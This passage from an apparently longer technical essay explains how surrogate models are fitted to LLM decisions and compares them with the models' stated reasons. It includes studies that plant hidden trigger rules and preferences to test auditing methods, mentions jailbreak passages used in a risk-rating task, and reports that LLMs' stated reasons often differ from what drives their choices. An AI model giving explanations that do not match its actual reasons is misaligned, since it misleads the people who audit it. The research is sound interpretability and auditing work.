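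Sometimes the analyst can't run the underlying model. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, relies on race and sex. They had scores but no access to the model, so they fitted many substitutes and reported the range of reliance among those that performed well. To apply the result to COMPAS, they had to assume that at least one of these substitutes relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. The corresponding assumption is false in the log without D, because every surrogate that reaches 68% accuracy relies on length and the LLM doesn't. Anyone who can send the LLM an edited prompt can test the assumption directly.

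## Choices between two options: a fitted model compared with the LLM's stated reasons

An analyst may be able to explain an LLM's choice using either the reason the LLM gives or the coefficients of a surrogate model. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the two explanations on thousands of choices between pairs of options. They then edited some of the prompts to test which explanation better predicted what the LLM would do.

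### The problems and the surrogate

Each problem describes two options by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In the drugs theme, the attributes are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the LLM must pick the drug with the better five-year outcome for patients. The policy and software themes have the same structure with different attributes. Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each option is better on at least one attribute, so every problem involves a trade-off. They also chose goals that leave room for interpretation, to avoid implying a correct answer.

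Each theme has 400 training problems and 100 test problems. Each problem comes in four versions, which combine two orders of the attributes with both ways of labelling the options A and B. Three runs of every version give 4,800 training responses and 1,200 test responses per theme for each LLM. The LLMs were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and Ministral-3-14B from Mistral, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting, which differ in how much the LLM reasons before it answers. Each answer is one line with the chosen option and the most important attribute, for example "A. Safety."

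Freedman and Toni fitted a separate surrogate for each theme, LLM and setting. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1, so the feature $d_{tf}$, which is A's level on attribute $f$ minus B's, runs from −2 to 2. The target $y_t$ is the number of times, out of three, that the LLM chose A on version $t$:

$$y_t \sim \text{Binomial}(3, p_t), \qquad \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_{tf}.$$

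The intercept $\beta_0$ captures any general preference for whichever option is labelled A. Because the experimenters set the levels, the features are only weakly correlated, which avoids most of the problems that drug names and prompt length caused in the invented log.

### The driver of a choice

The contribution of an attribute is its coefficient times its difference, $\beta_f d_{tf}$. Freedman and Toni call the attribute with the largest contribution towards the predicted option the driver of the choice. Here is one choice with invented coefficients, in the order of importance that they found for GPT-5-mini on drugs, and an intercept of zero:

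| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | medium | high | −1 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Safety | high | low | +2 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Durability | medium | medium | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Adherence | medium | low | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.0, so the surrogate gives A a probability of 73%. Safety is the main reason it favours A, even though efficacy has the largest coefficient, because efficacy favours B here and the drugs differ by two levels on safety.

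In the other 27% of runs, the LLM should choose B and would probably name efficacy. That is a sensible reason for choosing B, but it doesn't match the driver, which is still based on the predicted option, A. For some analyses, Freedman and Toni therefore use a second definition, in which the driver is the attribute that most favours the option the LLM actually chose. The results below depend on which definition each analysis uses.

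### Does a model that predicts a judge describe the judge?

The surrogates predicted 80.4% of the LLMs' choices on the test problems. This is close to the limit set by random variation. Two responses to the same problem, across all its versions and runs, agreed only 73.3% of the time, which means that a rule with one answer per problem could match at most about 84% of single choices. For comparison, an equal-weight rule adds up the four differences and picks A if the sum is zero or more:

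| Theme | Surrogate matches choice | Equal-weight rule matches choice | Stated attribute matches driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 70.3% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 69.2% | 61.0% |

Psychologists were debating what such a result means decades before LLMs existed. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) fitted regression equations to the judgments of people who rated others from test scores and similar data. He held that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had discovered the mental process. If a judge's ratings follow $X + Y$, the formula $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$ predicts them just as well (as long as the sum isn't negative), and the ratings give no reason to prefer either. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share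 a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure. He compared a regression equation to the chemical formula, and considered a model that predicted well a sufficient description for scientific purposes.

Dawes made a more damaging argument in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). Linear models of human judges often predicted real outcomes, such as students' grades, better than the judges did. In 1971 Dawes had suggested that this was because a model keeps a judge's valid principles and drops the effects of fatigue, headaches and boredom, but a year later he wrote "I was wrong." For each of several tasks, an assistant had built 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only their signs. On average these predicted the outcomes about as well as the models of the judges did, and models with equal weights predicted them better still.

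Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published these results in 1974. In one task, students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students. As Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Models fitted to these predictions reached 0.50, models with random weights 0.51 and models with equal weights 0.60.

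These correlations are with an outcome in the world, whereas a surrogate has to match the judge's own decisions, so equal weights could predict grades well and still imitate the judge poorly. Freedman and Toni tested imitation, and equal weights did 11 percentage points worse than fitted ones. I take this as good evidence that the coefficients carry information about the LLMs, though less than the gap suggests. If the attribute levels are independent and equally likely, the four differences add up to zero in about a quarter of the problems. In those cases the equal-weight rule picks A by default and is right about half the time. On the remaining problems it would be right about 76% of the time.

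Weights can be some way off without doing much harm to the predictions. This explains Dawes's result, but it also means that a surrogate can predict choices well and still have coefficients that rank the attributes wrongly. Dawes gives the example of $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$, which have a correlation of 0.80 when $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. If $X$ and $Y$ are differences between two options and follow normal distributions, the two formulas pick the same option in about 80% of cases, even though they disagree about which attribute matters more.

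The model can also have the wrong form, even when it fits well. Dawes gave three reasons why a linear model usually fits: it approximates any relation in which more of a variable always pushes the outcome in the same direction, noise in the outcome only shrinks the weights, and noise in the variables makes the best-fitting relation straighter. In an example from Birnbaum (1973), the data followed a multiplicative rule, but an additive model had a correlation of 0.930 with them, while a multiplicative model fitted by a standard method reached only 0.899. The mistake was obvious in a plot, because the curves for different values of the second variable weren't parallel. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed clinicians' diagnoses collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl, and found that models that included the scatter of a patient's test scores fitted the diagnoses better than the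 linear model did.

Freedman and Toni looked for such effects with two more flexible surrogates. One has separate coefficients for differences of one level and two levels. The other is a smoothed table with a separate entry for each combination of the four differences, so it can represent interactions. Agreement with the LLMs' choices was 80.4% for the original surrogate, 80.5% for the first alternative and 80.6% for the second. The first alternative gave the same driver as the original in 96% of cases and the second in 93%. These results give some support to the additive form, although the table has little data for rare combinations and relies on an additive model there.

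### How often the stated reason matches the driver

Hoffman also compared fitted weights with stated ones by asking his judges to divide 100 points among the items of information according to their importance. The linear model predicted one judge's ratings almost perfectly, yet that judge's points differed noticeably from the fitted weights. The points and weights agreed closely for another judge, whose ratings the model predicted less well. So even when a linear model fits a person's judgments, the person may describe the weights incorrectly.

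The LLMs named the fitted driver in 61.0% of responses, ranging from 37% for non-thinking GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for thinking GPT-5-mini on policy. Some of the mismatches come from the first definition of the driver. In the 19.6% of responses where the LLM chose the option the surrogate did not predict, its stated reason can match the driver only if the LLM names an attribute that counts against its choice. If that never happens, the stated reason matches in 61.0/80.4, or about 76%, of the responses where the surrogate predicted the choice correctly.

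On the other hand, a good deal of agreement would occur even if the LLM named one of its chosen option's advantages at random. With independent and equally likely levels, each option is better on exactly one attribute in 24% of the problems. In those problems, an LLM that names its chosen option's only advantage must agree with a surrogate whose coefficients are all positive. Over all problems, random picks of this kind would match the driver at least 59% of the time under the second definition. The LLMs' stated reasons match it more often than that, but the margin is smaller than it would be against a baseline of one in four.

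In many of the mismatches, two attributes contribute almost equally, so it matters little which one ranks first. Freedman and Toni measure how close they are by the margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions towards the option the LLM chose. (In the worked example it is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4.) The stated attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest margins, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. I would expect some of this drop even if the LLM picked its stated attribute at random from the chosen option's advantages, because the margin tends to be large when that option has only one advantage.

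Freedman and Toni used two control themes to test whether the method gives weight to attributes that shouldn't matter. They replaced durability in the drugs theme with packaging symmetry in one and the thickness of the label's border in the other. The LLMs named these attributes in 0.2% to 0.3% of responses, and the attributes were the fitted driver in 1.1% to 1.6%. The surrogates therefore don't give every attribute a large weight. But this is a fairly easy test, because neither attribute has any plausible connection to patients' health. It is harder to know whether a surrogate ranks safety and efficacy correctly, though researchers can check this when they have planted the weights themselves, as in the studies in the next section.

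Freedman and Toni also asked each LLM, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute's difference was on a scale from 0 to 1. The attribute with the highest score matched the driver in 61.3% of cases, only slightly more often than the directly stated reason did. In three of the eight settings, attributes on which the two options were equal still got a positive score in about 88% of cases. Such attributes can't have decided the choice, so in those settings the LLM seems to have taken the question partly to mean how much an attribute matters in general. Some stated reasons may also partly reflect this general importance.

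### Removing the driver

The comparison shows that the two accounts differ, but not which is the better guide. To find out, Freedman and Toni edited the prompts and ran the LLMs again. They tested GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policy and Ministral-3-14B on software, all in non-thinking mode. Each edit either removed an attribute from the prompt or set it to medium for both options.

In 314 cases the stated attribute differed from the driver, here under the second definition. The edits changed the LLM's choice in these shares of them:

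| Edit | Fitted driver | Stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% (186 cases) | 36.0% (113 cases) |
| Set it to medium for both | 59.6% (187 cases) | 30.6% (96 cases) |

This is the strongest evidence in the study because it comes from the LLMs' behaviour on new prompts and doesn't depend on how well the surrogate fits the old ones. When the surrogate and the LLM's stated reasons point to different attributes, the choice more often depends on the surrogate's. The two kinds of edit give similar results, so the difference can't be explained by a prompt looking odd when an attribute is missing. The 314 cases include several versions of the same problems, so the rates are less precise than they would be with 314 different problems, but a gap of 23 to 29 points is large.

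The LLM kept its choice in the other 40.8% of cases when the fitted driver was removed. Some of these cases may be consistent with the surrogate, because the driver is only the largest contribution to a choice and the others may be enough without it. Suppose drug A is one level better on efficacy and on safety but two levels worse on adherence. With the coefficients above, the contributions are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.8, which add up to 1.3. Efficacy is the driver, but without it the sum is still 0.1, so the surrogate predicts that the LLM will still choose A. In the first example, removing safety lowers the sum from 1.0 to −0.8, so the surrogate predicts a switch to B.

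The 40.8% therefore mixes choices that had enough other support with choices for which the surrogate identified the wrong attribute. Comparing the predicted and observed change in each case would be a sharper test. The LLMs also sometimes change their choice between runs of an unedited prompt, so some of the switches in both columns of the table would have happened anyway. This affects both columns about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it means the stated attribute mattered in fewer than 36.0% of these cases. Rerunning the unedited prompts would show how many fewer.

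The edits also support the surrogates' ranking of attributes. On policy, for example, effectiveness had the largest coefficient for Qwen3-14B, and setting it to medium for both options changed 46% of choices, more than the same edit to any other attribute. The rank correlation between the coefficients and the effects of this edit across attributes was 0.80 for Qwen3-14B and 1.00 for Ministral-3-14B, though with only four attributes, high correlations can easily arise by chance.

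None of this settles Hoffman's question about the process, because his two formulas also give the same answer to every edited prompt. Editing prompts can, however, distinguish between two surrogates that fit the log equally well but disagree about which attribute a choice depends on, and that disagreement matters more for most practical purposes.

### Necessity and sufficiency without a surrogate

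*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) also tests LLMs' stated reasons, but by intervention alone. It covers eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including larger models than those in Freedman and Toni's study. In one task, the LLM matched a client, described by 18 features such as age and financial goals, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt (a trick to get round an LLM's safety rules). Each task had 100 invented cases, and the LLM had to rank its three most important factors from a fixed list.

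Pawar and colleagues scored each factor for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of three runs in which the decision changes when they alter only that factor. Sufficiency is the share of three runs in which the decision stays the same when they keep that factor and blank out the others, but leave the list of advisors or the ordinary request in place. The driver in an additive surrogate may not be necessary, as the efficacy example showed. With two options and no intercept, the driver is always sufficient, but so is every other attribute that favours the chosen option. Sufficiency is a much stricter test when the LLM has 13 advisors to choose from.

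| Measure | Advisors | Risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of cited order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation of cited order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations show that the LLMs' rankings contain some information about what their decisions depend on. The last two rows understate how well the LLMs did. In the advisor task, they compare the highest-scoring of 15 uncited factors with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones. Each score comes from three runs and is noisy, so an uncited factor will often score higher by chance. The three cited factors together had a mean necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited ones, even though selecting the highest scores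 favours the uncited group.

The mismatch is easier to interpret for the risk ratings. The LLMs cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other factor when present, yet harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had higher necessity and sufficiency. A reviewer who counted citations would therefore misjudge what raises the scores. As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of advisor decisions with a more sufficient but uncited factor fell from 76% to 40%, but the order of the cited factors did not steadily improve.

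This method doesn't assume additivity, but scoring 18 factors on both measures takes 108 extra runs for a single client. A fitted surrogate gives contributions for a new case without any extra runs. The scores also depend on how the text is edited. For two of the Claude models, replacing the first-cited risky passage with one from a different category changed the rating in 71% of runs, but replacing it with another passage from the same category still changed the rating in 31%. This suggests that much of a passage's apparent necessity comes from its wording rather than its category, though only the category appears in the LLM's explanation.

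## Planted preferences and rules: whether a surrogate finds what was put in

Nobody knows the true weights behind an ordinary LLM's choices, so researchers cannot check a surrogate's weights against them. One way around this is to train known preferences into an LLM and try to recover them by regression. Another is to make an LLM's output follow known rules and test which methods find those rules.

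### Preferences planted by training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models of 2024, the preferences of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent makes one kind of decision. Macbeth chooses between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Plunkett and colleagues drew five weights for each agent at random between −100 and 100, and the agent prefers the option with the larger sum

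$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square metres and decibels are comparable.

They then fine-tuned (further trained) each LLM on 50 choices by each agent. These 5,000 examples included the options and the preferred one, but never the weights. The weights can't be guessed from common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

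Each LLM made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent, and logistic regressions were fitted to these choices to find out what the LLM had learned. The features were the differences between the options on the five attributes, each divided by the attribute's range. Across all agents and attributes, the fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

These are good results for the surrogate. The planted weights were random, so the fitted weights were very unlikely to match them unless the training and the regression had both worked. A low correlation would have been harder to interpret, because either could have failed. The test also favoured the surrogate, since both it and the planted rule are weighted sums.

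### Why the correlation falls short of 1

Part of the shortfall comes from imperfect learning. If GPT-4o still leans towards high ceilings when it chooses for Macbeth, a regression that measures its behaviour correctly will give a different weight from the planted one. Plunkett and colleagues think such remaining common-sense preferences plausibly explain the deviations. Estimation error also contributes, because 50 choices between two options are not much data for five weights.

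A third part arises because Plunkett and colleagues ran the LLMs at temperature 0, where an LLM always gives its most probable answer. An LLM that slightly prefers option A then produces the same log as one that strongly prefers it. Weights of 60 and −30 also lead to the same choices as weights of 6 and −3, so the log shows the proportions between an agent's weights but not their overall size.

If some weighted sum gets all 50 choices right, the best-fitting coefficients in an unconstrained logistic regression are infinite, because doubling every coefficient always makes the observed choices more probable. The appendix of *Self-Interpretability* describes a standard normal prior on each weight, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weight probably lies between −2 and 2. The prior keeps the coefficients finite, but their size then depends on the prior and on the number of choices.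 An LLM with the same preferences would get larger coefficients from 100 choices than from 50.

A correlation doesn't change if all the fitted weights are too small by the same factor. It falls if the factor varies between agents, as it must here, because an agent with five small weights gets coefficients about as large as an agent with five large ones. The drop is small, however. If the regression recovered the relative sizes of each agent's weights exactly but gave all agents the same overall size, the correlation would still be about 0.98, because five random weights are rarely all small.

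Estimation error matters more. Even if an LLM had learned the planted weights perfectly, 50 choices per agent would give a correlation of only about 0.92 to 0.96, depending on how strongly the prior pulls the coefficients towards zero. This is a rough calculation that assumes the differences between options are independent and normally distributed. The results of 0.84 and 0.87 are below that range, so the LLMs probably did learn the weights imperfectly, but the imperfection is smaller than a comparison with 1 suggests.

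The analyst can also measure estimation error directly by splitting the choices into two halves, fitting the surrogate to each and correlating the two sets of weights. *JudgeProfile* (2026) applies this check to logistic weights fitted to the verdicts of LLM judges, and reports a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986 after correcting for the smaller size of each half. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609, so the differences between judges were much larger than the estimation error. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what the correlation would be without estimation error. With a reliability of 0.90, for example, an observed correlation of 0.84 would become 0.89.

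If an LLM's provider reveals the probability of each answer, an analyst can also recover the missing strength of preference. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) enters each trial twice, once as a choice of A and once as a choice of B, and weights the two rows by the LLM's probabilities for A and B. A 98% preference then influences the fit more than a 52% one. The paper then rescales each set of coefficients so that the largest is 100. This discards their overall size again, but the proportions between them are better estimated.

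Plunkett and colleagues also asked each fine-tuned LLM how heavily it weighted the five attributes. Its answers correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models without the fine-tuning. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for agents that were not in the examples. Noise in the fitted weights lowers all of these correlations, so the reports may be somewhat more accurate than they look. Because the weights were planted, there is some assurance that the surrogate is a fair standard for judging the reports. Freedman and Toni lacked that assurance when they compared surrogates with the stated reasons of models that had no planted weights.

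### Two rules in four cells

Weighted sums are the easiest case for a regression. An LLM may instead respond to a combination of features, which an additive surrogate can't represent. Two examples show what goes wrong, both using yes/no features A and B with all four combinations equally frequent.

In the first, the LLM acts only when A and B both hold. For example, it might add a warning only if a request names a drug and the user is a minor.

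| A | B | LLM acts | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The least-squares fit is $-0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B$. Its errors are all 0.25 in size, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. The variance in the LLM's decisions is 0.1875, so the fit explains two thirds of it. If the analyst predicts an action whenever the fitted value exceeds 0.5, the surrogate agrees with the LLM in all four cells.

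But adding A to a request always changes the LLM's decision if B holds and never does if B doesn't, so the coefficient of 0.5 is an average that matches neither case. Someone who read the coefficients as separate effects would expect A alone to trigger the action some of the time. Permutation importance doesn't show that the features work only together either, because shuffling either column lowers accuracy by the same amount, from 1.00 to 0.75.

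In the second example, the LLM acts when exactly one of the features holds.

| A | B | LLM acts | Linear prediction | Tree prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The LLM acts on half of the requests with A and half of those without it, and the same is true of B. A linear surrogate therefore gives both features a coefficient and a permutation importance of zero, although changing either feature always reverses the LLM's decision. A tree that splits on A and then on B reproduces the rule exactly. Shuffling either column lowers the tree's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.50, so the zero importances came from the linear surrogate and not from the LLM.

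An analyst who checks fidelity would notice a problem in the second example, where the linear fit explains none of the variance. In the first example agreement is perfect, so an analyst who checks only agreement would accept the misleading surrogate.

The coefficients also depend on how often A and B hold. If B held in 20% of requests, independently of A, the same exactly-one rule would give A a coefficient of 0.6 and B a coefficient of zero. Anyone reading that fit would conclude that A was the LLM's main criterion and B was irrelevant, even though the rule is symmetric in A and B.

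An additive surrogate can represent both rules if the analyst adds the product $AB$ as a column. The first rule is then $AB$ and the second is $A + B - 2AB$. Choosing which products to add is difficult because eleven features have 55 pairs and 165 triples, and most of them will be irrelevant. Trees search for combinations automatically, but the usual algorithms choose one split at a time. Under the exactly-one rule, splitting on A first brings no improvement on its own, so the algorithm may stop there or first split on an unrelated feature that looks useful by chance.

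### Rules planted in the instructions

In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025), Sovrano tested whether existing explainable AI (XAI) methods find such combinations. He used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Each LLM received prompts of the form "Explain air pollution", on between 4,179 and 10,544 topics in climate, health and gender equality.

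Beforehand, the LLM itself scored every topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, including how common, positive and interdisciplinary it is. The surrogate used these scores as features to predict the explanation's length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, along with three scores from an LLM judge.

A program then added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's scores met a set condition. Sovrano used three sets of conditions:

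| Set | Condition | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | commonality at most 4 (otherwise the opposite instruction) | explain in one sentence (otherwise in several paragraphs) |
| Conjunction | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3 | write several paragraphs; from positivity 4, also use subjective negative framing |
| Non-convex | as for the conjunction, plus interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 | as for the conjunction, plus convoluted language |

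The last condition is called "non-convex" because it holds at scores of 1, 3 and 5 but not at 2 or 4. A straight line cannot capture this pattern, since its slope would be zero if all five scores were equally frequent. Pairing each condition with the outputs it should affect gives 14 planted triggers.

The program, not the LLM, checks the conditions. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can recover a rule from inputs and outputs, but not whether LLMs' own habits take the form of rules. In one respect the test is easier than an ordinary audit, because the logged features are the same scores that switched the instructions on, whereas an analyst's measurements would contain errors. When Sovrano reworded the scoring prompt on 80 topics, the wordings produced identical scores in 87.5% of cases.

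Three of the methods work as follows:

- RuleFit grows many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and turns their branches into yes/no rules such as "commonality below 3 and positivity above 2". It then fits a linear regression on these rules with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero.
- Global SHAP computes SHAP values by averaging the change that a feature makes to a prediction when it joins different combinations of the others. It then summarises their size over all cases. The result is a ranking of features, without thresholds or rules.
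- RuleSHAP, which Sovrano proposes, uses the SHAP ranking twice inside RuleFit. Features with high SHAP values are more likely to enter the trees, and rules built on them pay a smaller penalty in the regression.

The main score is the share of planted triggers for which the top-ranked rule is exactly right in its features, thresholds and output. For SHAP, which produces no rules, it is enough that a relevant feature ranks first. The averages over the five LLMs were:

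| Method | Single feature | Conjunction | Non-convex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Global SHAP (features only) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

RuleSHAP is designed to find interactions, and its largest gain over RuleFit is on conjunctions. Most of the gain comes from steering which features enter the trees. Removing that step lowers the overall score from 0.57 to 0.18, while removing the adjusted penalty lowers it only to 0.47.

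When the LLM judge's scores are left out, RuleFit's average rises to 0.57 and RuleSHAP's to 0.74, which shrinks RuleSHAP's lead from 26 points to 17. The non-convex column also overstates how well every method finds non-convex rules, because some of its triggers are conjunctions carried over from the second set. For GPT-4o in that condition, for example, RuleSHAP's top rule for length was that uncommon, positive topics get longer explanations. This rule is correct, and its coefficient was about 18 times the next rule's, but it is a conjunction with no gaps.

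The zero for decision trees also needs careful interpretation, since a tree can represent all of these rules. The strict scoring probably explains it. Each leaf of a large tree combines every condition on the path to it, so a rule with one condition comes out with several unnecessary ones. Most of the misses Sovrano examined had the right output or direction but a wrong feature or threshold.

A more forgiving measure is the correlation between two yes/no columns, one marking the topics that the top rule picks out and the other marking those that meet the planted condition. On this measure RuleSHAP's median was 0.76 and RuleFit's was 0.75. RuleFit is therefore about as good at finding the affected topics, but RuleSHAP is better at stating the condition correctly. This matters to an auditor who wants to know what sets off a behaviour, because two rules that pick out nearly the same logged topics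 can differ on new ones.

As with the planted preferences, some failures to recover a rule may be due to the planting. The single-feature rule should produce a strong link between length and commonality, yet the distance correlation between them (a measure that also picks up curved relationships) ranged from 0.87 for GPT-4o mini down to 0.15 for the smaller Llama model. The smaller Llama may have followed the instruction poorly, or too few of its topics may have been on one side of the threshold. The lowest distance correlation between interdisciplinarity and reading difficulty was 0.058, which is too weak for any method to recover the rule.

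RuleSHAP also kept between 943 and 2,316 rules per LLM across all the outputs. That is too many for an auditor to read, so they have to depend on the ranking, and the top-ranked rule was wrong for over two fifths of the triggers.

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the LLMs without planted rules. For the smaller Llama model, the rules it found predicted the direction of effects on new topics 97% of the time. One rule picked out 173 dense, uncommon and negative topics with subjective explanations, and an instruction to write objectively lowered the explanations' average subjectivity from 0.53 to 0.15. A rule can therefore be used to select prompts for special treatment. But the drop is weak evidence that the rule identifies the cause, since the same instruction would probably make explanations of other topics less subjective too. Sovrano recommends treating such rules as hypotheses and testing them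 by changing the prompts.

### Can a transformer be additive at all?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, raise a more basic objection to additive surrogates. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. An additive model of the tokens has the form

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i),$$

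where $w_i(t_i)$ is the weight of token $t_i$ at position $i$. Leemann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no transformer computes such a function for all sequences up to a given length of two or more. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect perfect perfect". In each layer, a transformer's attention mechanism replaces the vector at a position with a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can attend to, and the weights add up to 1. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are, so the transformer's output is the same for one "perfect" as for ten. The output of an additive model with a non-zero weight for "perfect" changes with each added copy, so the transformer can't be equal to such a model.

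The proof assumes that the transformer has no positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in real LLMs. It also treats the special token that models such as BERT place before every text as an ordinary token. If that token is always present, the tokens in the sequence are not all identical. With equal attention to every token, its share is $1/(k+1)$ beside $k$ copies of "perfect", so the average changes with $k$ and the contradiction no longer arises.

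Leemann and colleagues argue that positional embeddings make no practical difference, because the network would have to undo the averaging for more sequences than it can store. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a network can compute a regular function of the sequences without storing each one, just as a linear model handles infinitely many inputs with a few weights.

The experiments used real transformers (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all small by current standards), with positional embeddings and special tokens. The training data were random sequences from a ten-word vocabulary, and the log-odds of each label were an exact sum of word weights. The trained models gave nearly the same output however often "perfect" was repeated. A four-layer BERT gave about 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", about −2.6 for "worst", and 0.0 for "worst perfect". An additive model fitted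 to the repeated words would have to give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position, and so would predict −2.6 for "worst perfect".

These short texts were unlike the training sequences, which averaged 15 words, and an additive surrogate fits ordinary sequences better. When Leemann and colleagues fitted linear surrogates to the transformers' outputs on random sequences, the mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.51. The true log-odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear surrogate fails to explain less than a tenth of their variance, which would make the transformers close to additive on typical sequences, though not exactly additive.

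Their own surrogate, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and averages the values in the way that attention does:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

With values of 2.5 and −2.6 and equal importances, the surrogate predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", which is almost exactly right. Its errors on the random sequences ranged from 0.07 to 0.28. It also predicted the effect of deleting up to ten words from a text with as much as 70% less squared error than the next-best method. The objection therefore matters somewhat in practice for word-level explanations such as LIME's.

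The theorem is much less relevant to surrogates built on higher-level features. It concerns a sum over tokens that has to hold for texts of every length, including absurd ones. A surrogate of condo choices has five features, one per attribute, and the prompts have a fixed layout. No prompt in that study states the ceiling height ten times, so the repeated-word argument doesn't apply. A transformer can combine the tokens of "45 feet" non-additively and still use the resulting length as one term in a sum. The fine-tuned GPT-4o models evidently came close to doing this, since regression could not otherwise have recovered so much of the planted weights.

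*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) gives an example without planted weights. A linear regression on job candidates' attributes explained 90% of the variance in the scores Gemini 2.0 gave them, and the paper concludes that the LLM behaves as if it applied a weighted sum. That is a fair description of its scores overall, but an $R^2$ of 0.90 can't rule out interactions that affect few candidates. If the LLM marked down a combination of attributes that occurs in 2% of profiles, the regression could miss this almost entirely and still fit about as well. Finding it would take a surrogate with product terms, or test profiles that contain the combination often enough.

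## Medical risk estimates: coefficients compared across three LLMs

Researchers can check a surrogate's coefficients against medical knowledge even when nobody planted the LLM's weights. If a coefficient suggests that a known risk factor lowers an LLM's estimate of heart risk, either the LLM or the fit is probably wrong. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such coefficients in surrogates of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used versions from 2023 and 2024, which are old by late 2026, so the numbers below are weak evidence about the LLMs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell.

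### Twenty thousand simulated patients

Han and colleagues chose 20 risk factors for cardiovascular disease and generated 20,000 patients at random. They drew numerical variables such as blood pressure from wide, skewed distributions that cover healthy and abnormal values. For yes/no variables and smoking status, they gave each category an equal share of patients. They described each patient to the LLMs in one sentence and asked for only the percentage risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. Each LLM answered ten times per patient at temperature 0. The surrogate was a linear regression of the answers on the patient's variables.

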